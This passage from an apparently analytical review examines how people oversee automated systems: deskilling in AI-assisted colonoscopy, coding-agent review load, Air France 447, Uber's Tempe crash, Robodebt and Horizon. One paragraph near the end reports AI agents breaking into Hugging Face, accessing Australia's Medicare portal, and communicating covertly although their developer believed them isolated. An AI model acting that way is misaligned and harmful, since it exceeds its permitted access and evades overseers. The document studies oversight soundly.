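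Budzyń and colleagues suggest that other randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. In the second period alone, detection was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, which would look like a gain from the software. Zhou replies that their suggestion is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's control group had been using AI.

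The fall also varied widely. At one clinic, detection without AI dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%, while at another it barely changed, from 21.7% to 20.9%. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 men from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women performed about a quarter of the examinations but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the shortfall in detections. Some of this may be regression to the mean, in which a group that scores unusually well in one period, partly by luck, usually scores closer to average in the next. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the clinics with high initial rates.

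The decline was also fast. The doctors performed 734 examinations with AI, or about 39 each, compared with the thousands each had already performed. In the skill model above, an expert who hands over half of her work would have to lose about 17% of her skill a month to fall this far in three months. Osmani doubts that a true loss of skill could happen so quickly, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly think that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but a clinic could probably correct a habit sooner than it could rebuild a skill.

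### Whether the doctors had shifted their attention

The letters the journal published mostly accepted the fall but disagreed about what it meant. In one, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and give their attention to other parts. A doctor whose software looks for growths might put more effort into exposing every fold of the bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the software is missing or wrong. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with the software off.

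This is a reasonable account of how a good clinic might use the software, but van de Sande and colleagues overstate the evidence when they claim that the Polish study shows reallocation "already happening". The study showed a loss in one part of the doctors' job but no gain elsewhere, and nobody measured what they did with any attention they saved.

Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried about how doctors search. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less over the image when AI was on, and they more often mistook normal tissue for a growth. Doctors may be waiting for the software's marker instead of searching systematically. If trainees learn to work this way, they may never develop the search pattern of a good endoscopist.

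In a reply printed with the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as a source of hypotheses and said the field now needed trials to determine "whether this effect is genuine".

### Results from Japan and Norway

Two other groups have followed doctors for much longer, and neither found a decline in unaided detection.

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 53 | 13 |
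| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 2,356 | 3,274 |
| Length of study | 6 months | 3 years | About 3½ years |
| How doctors came to work without AI | Software off on some days | Software in only half of the rooms | Software removed after a period of use |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Improved or stayed about the same | No significant change |

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied doctors at a single Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. They matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, and tracked the doctors' results with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises or falls as a doctor's detection rate departs from a standard. They also grouped the doctors by their performance before AI was introduced. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026)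 gives the number of doctors as 53. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations kept improving in the rooms without AI. Those who had found fewer neither improved nor declined significantly.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed the result but noted that it came from one centre, that the team included developers of the software, and that no beginners took part. It also contrasted the result with a decline among Polish doctors, which it described as greatest among the less experienced, although all 19 of the Polish doctors were very experienced.

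The study had no group that never used AI, so the Japanese doctors who improved over three years might have improved as much or more without it. Working regularly in rooms without the software may also have kept them in practice. If so, the result is encouraging for clinics that use AI part of the time but less informative about clinics that use it for everything.

A 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, reported that in the Japanese data, doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, than doctors working with it. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Alternatively, sicker patients may have ended up in the rooms without AI despite the matching, which would make unaided detection look better than it was. That wouldn't by itself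 explain why some doctors improved over time.

The Norwegian study is the most direct test so far. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require lab analysis of the tissue. Mori also co-authored the Polish study.

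The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Each had done about 180 examinations with AI, several times as many as the Polish doctors. Adjusted for differences between the doctors, the odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside this range, so a decline that steep looks unlikely in Norway. A smaller decline is still possible, since the lower limit corresponds to a fall from 28% to about 23%.

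The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. The remaining gain over the starting rate disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. Three of the seven, all with below-average rates at the start, did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, so the final average comes mostly from the other four. More than a year passed between the first and last phases, and one would expect junior doctors to improve in that time. Without a comparison group of juniors who never had AI, the study cannot show whether AI kept these doctors from learning as much as they otherwise would have.

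The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors found adenomas in fewer patients but found as many advanced adenomas, which suggests that they mostly missed small growths. A measure that excludes polyps under 5 mm could fail to detect that loss. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from their software, which was a different product, so they may never have relied on it much.

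In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review published in October, Sánchez (2026) found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills, and classed it as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect. Sánchez last searched the literature on 20 August but didn't include the Norwegian trial, which had appeared in June, or the Japanese study. Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, cites an observational study that found a decline and a prospective trial that didn't, and calls the evidence inconsistent. That seems right, but the Norwegian result should carry more weight because the researchers planned it in advance and observed the doctors for longer. The Polish study gives clinics good reason to monitor unaided detection, but it can't reliably predict how much of that skill a clinic will lose.

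### Accountants whose software was withdrawn

In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied an accounting firm that had used a program for more than a decade to manage clients' fixed assets, such as machines and buildings. When the firm stopped using the program, accountants who were supposed to understand this work had trouble doing it themselves.

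Rinta-Kahila and colleagues trace the loss to complacency in both the staff and the organisation, which made people less aware of what the program was doing, less active in maintaining their own competence, and less careful in assessing its output. Each lapse makes the next harder to notice. Someone who no longer follows the calculation can't easily check the result, and if she doesn't check it, nothing reminds her that she has forgotten how it works. Neither the accountants nor their managers had to face the loss while the program was running.

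A loss like this can stay hidden because clients still get correct accounts on time. Strauch described the same problem with good automation and weak operators, but here it became apparent only when the program was withdrawn.

The study is a detailed account of one firm, so it is better evidence of how skill can erode than of how often it does. It has no test scores from before the firm adopted the program. Some of the trouble may also have arisen because employees never acquired the skill, since anyone who joined in the program's later years might never have done the work by hand.

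### Programmers who practise with AI

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers solve practice problems and compete for ratings, from 2018 to 2025. Nothing on the site stops them from using AI when they practise. Some of these users also reached the finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, or the International Olympiad in Informatics. Both contests ban AI and supervise contestants in person.

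Yao distinguishes programmers who let AI replace their practice from those who practise with its help, and expresses the difference as

z = L(e, a), with L(0, a) = 0

where z is the skill a person has without AI, e is the effort she puts into practice and a is how much she uses AI. More effort builds more skill, and AI increases what she gets out of that effort. But if she makes no effort, she builds no skill, however much AI she uses. Two programmers with the same a can therefore submit equally good solutions and end up with very different skills, and only a test without AI would reveal the difference.

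The contests' qualifying rounds should filter out people who have let AI do their practice. Ordinary users include both people who have done this and people who haven't, so if the filtering works, heavier use of AI should go with slower progress among ordinary users but not among those who qualified.

Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for traces of it in how people practised: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick retries after a failure. The results were roughly what he predicted:

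- *Ordinary users*: those who showed this pattern more strongly, by one standard deviation, gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT came out. The average gain was 300.
- *Users who had reached the finals of either contest*: the pattern had no statistically significant association with rating gains.
- *ICPC finalists who began competing in the AI era*: those who moved further towards the pattern had somewhat higher team scores, but this fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055) and comes from only 67 people.

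Yao looked hard for other explanations, and some of his findings weaken the case that AI explains the pattern. Practice habits didn't change abruptly when ChatGPT came out. Users who had started before the release of either ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant, showed the same first-attempt success at the same stage of their careers. The increase in first-attempt success was largest on fairly difficult problems and absent on the easiest, where AI would have been most reliable. The pattern may therefore partly reflect a gradual change in how people practise that has little to do with AI.

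The contrast between finalists and others is also fragile, and Yao calls it suggestive. To measure practice after ChatGPT's release, he had to drop people who had become inactive, which removed 43% of the finalists and 34% of the others. Under the loosest definition of "active", the pattern was associated with slower progress among finalists too.

Still, the distinction between the two ways of practising helps in thinking about overseers. A programmer who rarely retries a failed solution gets little practice at debugging, the skill on which Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap. An employer looking at her record would see only that her solutions usually worked the first time.

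### When people keep what they learned

The best example of a system that left people better at their jobs is the AI that suggested replies to the customer-service staff studied by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. According to Yao, staff who had used it still handled chats faster during outages than they had before it arrived. Employers rarely plan an outage, so the staff had no chance to prepare.

This is evidence against the idea that relying on a system necessarily makes people worse at the work. But faster chats give little indication of whether the staff had become better at noticing a bad suggestion.

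Studies of other workplaces show that automation's effect on skill depends heavily on how it is used. Yao cites a 2026 study of taxi drivers by Kanazawa and colleagues, in which AI suggestions about where to drive made less skilled drivers more productive but not more skilled. In a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues, practising patent lawyers drafted better with AI. In a later task without it, senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than those who hadn't, but more of them scored poorly and more scored well. An average effect of zero can therefore hide both people who learned from the AI and people who relied on it instead of learning.

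Trainees can lose practice without choosing to. A 2019 study by Beane found that robotic surgical equipment gave the expert at the console control of the whole operation, which left trainees with less to do. The approved ways of learning stopped working, and some trainees found unofficial ones. A hospital in this position could have excellent surgeons for years before anyone noticed that it was training too few new ones.

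### Staff who overrode faulty risk scores

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than the participants in the experiments above, most of whom missed the majority of a system's errors. The staff answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate, using a tool that computes a risk score from public records. For a time, the tool displayed wrong scores in some cases because of a technical fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the correct ones.

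The staff changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they weren't simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, and often overrode it, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. Nobody had planted the errors or told the staff to look for them, and the decisions affected real families. Several of the usual objections to laboratory studies therefore don't apply here, and the evidence in this case favours the overseers.

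One likely reason is that the staff had evidence of their own. They had heard what the caller said and could look into the family's history, so they had grounds to doubt a low score if a call described serious injuries. A participant with only the system's output and a vague sense of the subject has much less evidence to judge by. The tool was also fairly new, so many of the staff had probably learned to judge these calls without it. The result may not hold after years of use.

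Staff can also overlook a fault that affects every case. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians, who saw the alerts one patient at a time, might have learned to distrust them. But a missed case produced no alert, so finding the miss rate was a task for the systemic layer of oversight.

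### Reviewing the work of agents

Overseers of coding agents have too much to look at, unlike Bainbridge's bored operators. In a July 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues report that output is outpacing review. At Anthropic, agents do six hours of work for every hour an employee works, which suggests how large the imbalance can become.

If agents produce more changes than a team can review carefully, the number of faults that reach users can grow faster than output, even if agents make no more errors per change than people did. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a team reviews 100 changes a week, 2% of them are faulty, and a careful review catches 60% of the faults. On average, 0.8 faults get through each week. If agents triple the number of changes and the team has no more time, each review is a third as long. If these shorter reviews catch only 30% of the faults, an average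 of 4.2 of the six faults get through, about five times as many as before.

Developers may stop approving each step as they gain experience with an AI agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) reported that new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it carry out every action without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

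Experience seems to change the kind of oversight as well as the amount. New users mostly keep the agent at the third level of Endsley and Kiris's scale, where the person must agree before the system acts. Experienced users more often move to the fourth, where the system acts unless someone stops it. This could be sensible, because people who have to approve dozens of harmless commands may stop reading them, and watching the overall direction instead may help them notice sooner that the agent has misunderstood the task.

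The same figures could come from complacency. An interruption may mean the user spotted a fault, but she may have changed her mind or remembered something she forgot to ask for. People who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions are also likely to be the ones it serves well, so the difference may partly reflect who stays. To find out whether experienced users oversee agents better, someone would have to examine the finished work and count the faults that users let through.

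## Accident reports and public inquiries

After a fatal accident, investigators can often reconstruct what an overseer saw and did, second by second. Public inquiries do much the same for office decisions made over years. Two of the four cases here involve people supervising a vehicle that was moving by itself. In the other two, a public body trusted a computer's figures over the people who disputed them.

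### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigator, published its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* in 2012.

Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot then disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots were in charge. The one at the controls pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

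The pilots had all the authority they needed, and the engines and control surfaces responded normally. Icing made the speed wrong for only 29 seconds on the left-hand display and for at most 61 seconds on the right-hand one. But in under a minute, the aircraft had left the range in which it could fly safely.

They also had a signal. A synthetic voice repeated the word "stall", at one point continuously for 54 seconds, and the airframe shook. Neither co-pilot ever mentioned the warning. The BEA found several possible reasons:

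- A different alarm, about altitude, had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the main stall warning began, and the pilots may not have picked out the new sound.
- Short stall warnings just after the autopilot disconnected may have seemed spurious.
- No visual display confirmed the stall, because the computers had stopped showing the speed limits.
- The flight director was at times directing the pilots to raise the nose.
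- The pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. The shaking can suggest this to a pilot whose training linked it with high speed.

The warning also stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle of the wings as invalid. The captain came back about a minute and a half into the emergency. The warning kept starting and stopping, and he didn't identify the stall either.

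Most obviously, the crew lacked information about the original fault. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but no message on the screen made this clear. The pilots got a list of consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and had to work out the cause themselves. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could lead a crew to worry about flying too fast instead of too slowly. The second co-pilot spent much of the critical first minute reading these messages and trying other instrument sources. He couldn't easily see what his colleague was doing with the control stick.

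The evidence from this crash fits a failure to acquire skill better than it fits deskilling, the explanation people often give. Neither co-pilot had any in-flight training in the skill they needed most, flying by hand at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is much smaller. They had practised approaching a stall only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude, when they knew the warning was coming. The pilot flying may have aimed for a nose-up angle of about 12.5 degrees because he remembered it from the stall procedure for take-off. Some loss of skill is also possible, since an internal Air France review had found that some long-haul pilots flew poorly by hand.

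The BEA examined earlier cases in which aircraft lost their airspeed readings in cruise, and found that those crews never applied the emergency manoeuvre for this fault either. Almost all who heard a stall warning thought it surprising and irrelevant. Those crews survived, so skipping the procedure can't by itself explain the crash; the difference was the sustained climb. But the industry's safety plan relied on pilots following the procedure, and because the flights had ended safely, nobody had noticed that they weren't.

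Air France replaced the probes on its first aircraft the day before flight 447 took off, and replaced the rest of that model by 11 June. That summer it gave crews an extra simulator session on unreliable airspeed, high-altitude flight in the degraded mode and the approach to a stall. The BEA made 41 recommendations, including regular practice in recovering from high-altitude stalls, training that includes real surprise, and a study of whether the cockpit should have a dedicated warning for this kind of fault. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that the crash led to new rules on airspeed sensors and changes in pilot training.

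### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The human operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road, keep her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

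| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
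| About 1 | | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The system failed to predict the woman's path partly because it discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The operators knew that people did this, since they routinely met such pedestrians on these routes and had trained for them with motorised dummies.

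Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to deal with the emergency during that second, but the system didn't alert her to it. The alert came too late to be useful, when the car was travelling at about 40 miles an hour and was less than four metres from the pedestrian.

An attentive operator wouldn't have needed the alert. The street lights were good enough to see by, nothing blocked the view, and the NTSB calculated that she would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash. The problem was inattention rather than a lack of skill. A television programme was streaming on the operator's phone throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the loop 73 times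 in automated mode.

The investigators called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It fits the definition, since an experimental car at 45 miles an hour needs more checking than she gave it. It is less certain how much of the distraction the automation caused, because some people watch their phones in ordinary cars too. The best evidence for an effect of automation is that about 23 minutes earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, and nothing happened. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Parasuraman and Manzey expected learned carelessness to develop this way.

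She was not the only operator to break Uber's ban on phones. The company caught 18 operators doing so between April 2017 and February 2018. Cameras recorded every operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem, so nobody knows how many other violations they missed. There is no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed a recording of this operator, and she had received a performance bonus a few months earlier.

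Uber had also removed safeguards. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse. Even so, a standard family car seems to have had better protection against this crash than the test car with a professional overseer.

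When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had put the second person back and limited the cars to 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop. A camera sounded a chime if the operator looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to her supervisor. Uber also dropped the one-second delay and kept the manufacturer's braking on. These last two changes reduce the harm when the operator fails, and the others are meant to prevent that failure. The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require developers to submit safety assessments, and that Arizona require a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before allowing tests.

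### Robodebt

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government accused hundreds of thousands of people of having been overpaid benefits. A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes published its report on the scheme in July 2023.

The scheme compared the income people had declared to the benefits agency with their income according to the tax office. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only a total for a longer period, often a year. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights.

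Suppose someone earns 1,300 dollars a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the second half. She declares everything correctly.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings per fortnight | 1,300 | 0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | 650 | 650 |
| Benefit claimed | None | Full rate |

Her total income is 16,900 dollars, and averaging it over 26 fortnights gives 650. The system therefore treats her as having earned 650 dollars in every fortnight when she was unemployed. Suppose that benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned between 104 and 254 dollars a fortnight, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that, roughly the rule for unemployment benefit at the time. Earnings of 650 dollars would then reduce her benefit by

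0.5 × 150 + 0.6 × 396 = 312.60 dollars

a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights this becomes a debt of about 4,064 dollars, although she owes nothing. The agency could add a 10% recovery fee.

Robodebt's arithmetic was correct, so checking the sums would not have revealed the error. Someone had to notice that the method assumed steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. Compliance officers had previously dealt with such mismatches by hand and could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the agency largely removed them from the process and left recipients to prove the computer wrong.

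In effect, the recipients became the overseers. They knew better than anyone when they had worked, and a letter about a debt they didn't recognise was a clear sign that something might be wrong. But to challenge it they might need payslips from several years earlier, issued by employers that had since closed, and they had no power to stop the calculation. Many didn't understand how the agency had calculated the figure. Of the four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues, they met the one on good intentions but largely lacked the others.

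Some officials did have the knowledge and position to act. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law didn't allow debts based on averaging. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against such debts in individual cases, but the agency neither appealed nor changed the method. Front-line staff also complained. The commission found that the scheme was unfair and illegal, and that officials had failed to act on warnings. People had noticed the error and told those in charge, so this wasn't automation complacency in the usual sense.

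The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court, and later agreed to repay the money. The commission made 57 recommendations, including a clear legal framework for automated decisions, with plain-language explanations of how they work, and a body with power to monitor and audit them. An audit would be a better safeguard against this kind of error than more careful caseworkers, because the fault lay in the method and affected every case with irregular earnings.

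### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In 1999, the British Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system from the Japanese company Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches and had to make up any difference between the cash they held and the amount Horizon showed. Bugs sometimes made Horizon show shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office demanded the money and prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with the system.

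A subpostmaster could clearly see that something was wrong when the cash didn't match the screen. She might suspect the software because she had counted the money herself, but she couldn't see the full transaction records or what Fujitsu's engineers knew about faults. She also had little power to dispute the figure, since she had to accept the accounts to keep trading. The helpline told some callers that nobody else was having such problems. The Post Office and Fujitsu could have compared thousands of branches, but each subpostmaster saw only her own.

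A system's overall reliability doesn't show how likely a particular shortfall is to be false, although the Post Office often defended Horizon by pointing out how many transactions it processed correctly. Suppose that 12,000 branches each produce monthly accounts, and that a bug creates a false shortfall in one set of accounts in 10,000. The system is then right 99.99% of the time, but it still produces about 14 false shortfalls a year, or 144 in ten years. Prosecutors look at branches with shortfalls rather than a random sample, so false shortfalls are concentrated in the cases they see. The court therefore needs to know what share of unexplained shortfalls come from software faults.

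A change in English law made it harder to challenge computer evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this requirement burdensome and recommended repealing it, which Parliament did in 1999. Courts in England and Wales then returned to an older common-law presumption that a machine was working properly at the time unless there was evidence to the contrary.

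A defendant can challenge the presumption by producing evidence of a fault, and the prosecution then has to prove that the machine was reliable. This is a sensible way to save time with something like a set of traffic lights. But in the Horizon cases, Fujitsu and the Post Office, which was also the prosecutor, held most of the evidence of faults. Defendants therefore had to know what evidence to ask for before they could show a reason to ask for it.

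Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, tried to challenge the evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. At her trial in 2010, she had an expert witness and repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data. The jury convicted her of stealing more than 74,000 pounds, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and those of 38 others in 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon.

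That reversal followed a civil case brought by about 550 subpostmasters. In December 2019, the High Court ruled that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts from outside the branch. In 2024, Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute, because appeals would have taken too long.

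In July 2025, the public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report, which covers the harm to the victims and their compensation. Williams found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that Horizon's data were always accurate. He also found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

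Reform of the presumption has been slower than the quashing of convictions. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on how criminal courts should treat software-generated evidence. The presumption was still in force when the call closed in April 2025. The ministry wanted to separate complex systems like Horizon from routine digital material such as text messages and photographs, which courts handle in huge numbers. A return to section 69 might not be enough, because a certificate that a computer was working properly is reliable only if the person signing it knows enough about the system, and people were willing to vouch for Horizon in court.

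### How long people took to notice

The four cases differ widely in what the overseers could have done.

| | Overseer | Signal | What the overseer lacked | Main changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Two co-pilots, later the captain | Stall warning and shaking | Training for this situation, a clear display of the fault, time | New probes, training in high-altitude stalls and unreliable airspeed |
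| Tempe | Test operator | The view of the road; an alert 0.2 seconds before impact | Attention, and supervision to maintain it | Second operator, camera alerts, emergency braking kept on |
| Robodebt | Officials; in practice, the recipients | Debts that recipients disputed, legal advice, tribunal rulings | Recipients: records and authority. Officials: willingness to act | End of averaging as sole proof, repayment, proposed audits |
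| Horizon | Subpostmasters, the Post Office, Fujitsu | Unexplained shortfalls | Subpostmasters: data and authority. The Post Office: willingness to investigate | Quashed convictions, compensation, review of the presumption |

More training in the task would have helped most clearly in the first case. The operator in Tempe knew what to do but wasn't watching, and a better-trained subpostmaster would still not have had Fujitsu's records.

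In some incidents involving AI agents, people took days or weeks to discover what the agents had done. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), a group of its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although their developer believed they were isolated from one another. At ten seconds each, a person would need almost 200 hours to read them, and people are unlikely to search for conversations that they think can't take place. An agent also accessed Australia's Medicare portal in June, which came to light in August and became news in September. Agents can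 do these things without interrupting anyone's work, so there may be no equivalent of a stall warning or a cash shortfall to prompt someone to investigate.

### Blame and the nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for a failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision, whereas a "moral crumple zone" protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it by leaving a human operator to absorb the blame. One of her examples was the crash of Air France 447.

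The official reports partly support her argument. The BEA summarised the accident as a sequence of six events, five of which were things the pilots did or failed to do. The explanation after the list is mostly about training, displays, warnings and a reporting system that had missed the pattern in earlier incidents, but a reader who stopped at the list would blame the crew. The Tempe report lists the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and the company's weak supervision as a contributing factor. Both agencies state that they don't assign blame, but newspapers and courts also read their reports.

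An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Another charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

In May 2026, almost 17 years after the crash, the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter, reversing their 2023 acquittal. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and ordered each to pay the maximum fine of 225,000 euros. That sum is trivial for companies of this size. The presiding judge said that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. AP reports that both companies said they would appeal, so the ruling may not stand.

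The nearest human can still be at fault under Elish's argument. The Tempe operator had a clear view, working brakes and enough time, and she chose to have a programme playing. It seems fair to hold her partly responsible and to ask why the company never checked the camera it had pointed at her. The argument is much stronger for Robodebt and Horizon, where the blame brought debts and prison sentences and fell on recipients and subpostmasters who could neither inspect the system nor overrule it.

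Blaming the person using the software can also delay repairs to it. If a shortfall is treated as proof that the subpostmaster stole money, nobody sees a need to look for a bug, and each conviction then seems to confirm that the software works. The Post Office could cite earlier convictions as a reason to trust Horizon in the next prosecution.

### The failures that overseers catch

Accident reports don't show how often oversight works. Suppose an automated system fails dangerously 1,000 times. If overseers catch 990 of these failures, investigators write ten reports, each describing something an overseer missed. If overseers catch only 500, investigators write 500 similar reports. Someone who read ten reports from either case would conclude that people can't oversee machines, even though in the first case overseers caught 99% of the failures.

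The Tempe investigators came closer than most to counting successful interventions by operators. They found that Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car. In one of the other four, the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming car and struck a parked one. The intervention was arguably a success, but it was recorded only because it caused damage. The report does not count the times an operator braked for a pedestrian and drove on.

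Investigators also know how the accident ended. The 54-second stall warning sounded among other alarms, and the pilots had reason to distrust their instruments, but the warning seems impossible to miss to someone reading about it afterwards. The BEA partly corrected for this hindsight by looking at how other crews had reacted to the same fault.

Reports of incidents that end safely could supply some of the missing cases. Airlines already collect them, but the BEA found that crews' reports often left out how serious an event had been, which investigators discovered only when they analysed the recorded flight data. A pilot who has recovered easily may not think there is much to report. Offices that use decision software could keep a simpler record by logging every override and later checking whether the overseer was right.

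## Surveys of workers, employers and the public

Because records of successful oversight are incomplete, researchers also ask people directly how they check AI and whether they think their skills are declining. The answers are good evidence of what people worry about and what their jobs allow, but much weaker evidence of how well they check AI.

### Whose skills people worry about

Most American clinicians are concerned about overreliance on AI leading to deskilling. For Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients online between 11 and 14 March 2026. In the survey, 77% of the doctors, 70% of the nurses and 68% of the patients had this concern. With samples this small, the gap between doctors and nurses could easily be due to chance.

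The sponsor, Wolters Kluwer, stands to gain if clinicians distrust general chatbots. It publishes UpToDate, a medical reference service listed in its report among the places where clinicians verify AI answers.

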